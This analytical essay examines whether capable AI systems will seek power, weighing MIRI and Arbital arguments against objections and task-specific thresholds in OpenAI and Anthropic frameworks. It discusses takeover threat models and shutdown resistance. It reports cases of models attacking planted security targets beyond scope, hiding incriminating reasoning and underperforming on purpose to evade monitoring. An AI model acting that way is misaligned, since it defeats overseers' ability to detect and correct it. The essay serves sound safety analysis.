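MIRI argues that an AI capable of long tasks will also be persistent, because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. An AI managing the construction of a bridge would be goal-oriented in that it would have to find another supplier when the steel is late. This does not settle whether it would also resist an engineer who cancels the project.

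Suppose 95% of all possible goal-oriented systems would resist cancellation. If the bridge-builders that developers might actually train make up less than 5% of those systems, it is still possible that none of these bridge-builders would resist. One could reply that real bridge-builders face lawsuits and saboteurs, so they have to learn to overcome people as well as late deliveries, and might use the same skill against their owners. That may be right, but it is a claim about how training generalises and needs its own evidence.

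MIRI is more cautious about inferences between tasks when it discusses goals. It points out that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, and that good behaviour by a system with no chance of taking over is weak evidence of how a system with that chance would behave. The same caution should apply to inferring persistence against people from persistence at chess.

MIRI suggests picturing ASI, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work 10,000 times faster than humans and make about 200 years of progress a week. It accepts that experiments would slow them down. If 10% of research time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, a week yields only about ten weeks of progress. If 1% does, a week yields slightly less than two years. MIRI replies that ASI could replace many tests with careful planning and simulation, and could use tiny machines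 or microorganisms to make experiments faster. The disagreement is about how small the unavoidable share can become, which depends on chemistry and biology as well as on intelligence.

The comparison with chess comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes as calling the world "a larger chess board". Unlike a chess player, who starts with the same pieces as the opponent, a new AI system would start without humanity's factories and armies, and the outcome would depend on what people could do. MIRI argues that the real world offers a clever player more options than chess does, and that an artificial superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts and would need only one to succeed. If it made 20 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 88%. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because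 one failure could alert people to the others.

### Naming the abilities behind each danger

Arbital's list of advanced-agent properties avoids the need for a single scale of capability. It replaces the condition "c(S) is at least k" with specific properties, so the claim becomes "if S has A₁ and A₂, then S has P". When P is resisting shutdown, A₁ is knowledge of the off-switch and A₂ is planning across many subjects.

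A system has the planning property, which Arbital calls consequentialism, if it estimates P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y if it takes action X, and chooses an X that makes Y likely. Such a system will tend to use whatever strategies for reaching Y lie within the range of actions it can search. A chess program searches only chess moves, so it can't consider obtaining a faster computer. The dangerous property is the ability to combine knowledge from different subjects. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can learn from the other how to build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

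Other dangers require different abilities. A system skilled enough at protein design to develop self-replicating machinery could be decisive even if it were mediocre at everything else. Some thresholds, such as a system's knowing that it runs on a computer, do not depend on how capable people are, but others do. For example, people can no longer anticipate an AI's strategies once it finds options they cannot imagine, just as somebody in the 11th century would not have recognised the plans for an air conditioner as a way to cool a room.

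This is an improvement, because evaluators can look for each ability separately. But consequentialism is partly a tendency, since it means *choosing* actions for their consequences. Including it makes the step to resisting shutdown much more plausible, but the dispute then becomes whether capable systems will have that tendency. One reader commented on Arbital that Yudkowsky alternates between discussing extremely powerful agents and systems at intermediate levels, which are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The difference matters because an intermediate system may have only half of the abilities that a danger requires.

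### Do systems become more goal-directed as they become more capable?

If systems above some level of capability would pursue goals, then capability is connected to power-seeking, because a system that pursues goals and understands its situation would have reasons to seek power.

Several arguments support this thesis. People want results, so companies have an incentive to build systems that pursue them. Training might also produce goal-directed systems unintentionally, because the simplest solution to a complicated enough task may be a system that makes its own plans. A system with conflicting preferences works against itself, so it has a reason to remove the conflicts if it can modify itself.

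The main objection is that "goal-directed" is too vague to support the conclusion. In a strict sense, a goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. For many ways of scoring outcomes, extra resources always help, so a utility maximiser has a reason to control as much as it can. In a looser sense, a household robot is goal-directed if thousands of fixed responses, such as picking up any cup it finds on the floor, reliably leave the house tidy. It never looks for new ways to tidy. Customers' willingness to pay for a tidy house gives companies little reason to sell them a utility maximiser, especially if utility maximisers are dangerous. Employers, too, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's interests in surprising ways.

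The usual reply is that fixed responses fail in unfamiliar situations, so demand for robots that can cope with anything will favour robots that plan. This seems correct, but it doesn't show how much planning they need. A robot needs much less planning to get around a child in the kitchen than to stop its owner from switching it off.

A system that removes conflicts between its preferences does not always end up with a consistent goal. Suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, values coffee and juice equally, prefers juice to water, and prefers water to tea. If it notices a problem and decides to value juice and water equally, its preferences are still circular. How long a goal lasts also affects which resources are useful to the system. A system whose only goal is to win a five-minute chess game has no use for a power station that will open next year, but one whose goal is to raise a company's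 income forever might have a use for it.

Whether the thesis is an empirical claim depends on what "capable" means. On Legg and Hutter's measure, a more intelligent agent earns more reward across environments, so the definition already connects capability with achieving goals. If capability means accuracy at predicting protein structures, the definition implies nothing about goals, and researchers have to investigate whether there is a connection.

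OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides a little evidence. During an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then gave two models the hardest tasks from that evaluation in a simulation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, did so in none.

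This counts against the idea that every increase in capability brings more rule-breaking. However, OpenAI had taken particular care to train Astra to stay within its authorised scope, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which makes misbehaviour harder to detect. A defender of the threshold claim can also always say that k is higher than Astra's level.

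### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Another way to make k meaningful is to argue that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The argument is modeled on Turing completeness, the property of being able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A machine either has this property, as a programmable computer does, or lacks it, as a pocket calculator does.

According to this argument, people can form a concept of anything mathematics can describe and then reason about it as a single unit, as when they treat the decisions of thousands of traders as "a market". They can do this even for subjects evolution never prepared them for, such as quantum mechanics. Any mind in a world too large to memorise would need the same ability. Language models may instead have an enormous stock of learned patterns with blanks to fill in, and no way to invent new patterns.

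If this is right, k is the point at which a system gains one particular component, and nobody has to weigh tasks against each other. But it would be hard to tell when a system had reached k. A model that solves an unfamiliar puzzle may have invented a concept or combined two old ones. A test that ruled out the second possibility, such as founding a new science, would also be too hard for most people.

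The analogy with Turing completeness creates another problem, because some systems with only a handful of simple rules are Turing complete. If general intelligence is similar, existing networks may have passed the threshold long ago without dramatic results. Turing completeness also concerns what a machine could do without limits on time and memory, and two Turing-complete machines can differ a billionfold in how much they compute in a day. People are supposedly above the threshold, yet no single person can take over the world. Defenders of the argument accept that resources make the difference here. They worry that developers would not notice the new component and would keep scaling the system until it was far beyond human level.

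Critics also point out that planning, playing strategic games and using language all once seemed to require a general core, but programs learned each without any obvious sign of one. They expect generality to grow gradually as systems learn more complex and more widely useful methods.

A gradual increase in a system's ability to generate ideas can still have a sharp effect. Suppose each new idea leads to r further ideas on average. For r below 1, one idea leads to 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), ideas in total, counting itself. As r rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.9, the total rises from 2 to 5 and then 10, and at r = 1 it has no limit. In this model there is a real threshold, but systems just below it are already powerful, so developers would have some warning. This seems more plausible than an all-or-nothing component, although nobody knows how to measure r for an AI system.

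### Intelligence and power

A scale of intelligence might also be a poor measure of power. A genius in the Stone Age spent much of the day finding food and water, while a person of average intelligence today can fly to another continent. Most of the difference comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that people have built up and shared. The Manhattan Project employed some of the cleverest physicists alive but still needed about 100,000 people and several years. A system somewhat more intelligent than any one person might therefore be far less powerful than a society.

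MIRI's argument partly avoids this objection by comparing ASI to a nation of scientists. An AI system can also read much of what people have written, run in many copies, and share what one copy learns with the rest. But at least initially, people would decide how much hardware, money and access the copies get.

Large companies also test the idea, because they can do far more than any individual and they pursue profit, yet governments mostly keep them under control. Arbital replies that corporations have relatively few of the advanced-agent properties. Their employees also have conflicting interests and leak secrets, which copies of one program might not do. The comparison with companies is therefore a good objection to inferring a takeover from one system's score on an intelligence test, but a weaker objection to a claim about a million coordinated copies. Anyone making that claim should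 still say how much inference compute the copies need and how they would get it.

### Thresholds that name a task

AI developers need to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards, and the phrase "sufficiently capable" does not help them do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead tracks particular capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It uses two levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to such harm, and Critical, for those that could open unprecedented ones.

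In cybersecurity, both levels refer to zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. OpenAI describes a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits to attack well-defended systems remotely, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A Critical model can do at least one of the following:

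- find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems and with no human help
- plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general aim

Reaching one of these thresholds means that a model requires safeguards, not that it is expected to attack anyone. OpenAI requires protection against both misuse of a Critical model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. This requirement can therefore apply whether or not capable systems tend to seek power.

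On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the host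 computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are much more informative than a position on a general scale, but the verdict still required expert judgment. OpenAI's summary of the verdict matches the condition about unknown flaws, which requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. Its announcement, however, describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system, so experts had to judge which systems count as hardened and how far those successes would extend to other systems. ExploitBench alone could not have determined the verdict, because writing an exploit for a known flaw is a different task from finding an unknown one. The V8 results also come from a version with special access for cybersecurity work, not the default one.

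It is harder to show that a model is below a threshold than above it, because the model may fail a test due to poor elicitation or on purpose. OpenAI reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. This is a good reason to strengthen safeguards as soon as evaluators cannot rule a capability out, as OpenAI did in August.

Anthropic, another leading developer, has also used thresholds that name tasks. MIRI quotes two that Anthropic associated with its AI Safety Level 4. The first is that a model can unambiguously copy itself, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. Evaluators can test parts of this, although no test can last indefinitely. The second is that AI models have become the main source of national security risk in a major area. This also depends on the size of other risks, so a model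 could cross the threshold without any change in what it can do if those risks shrank.
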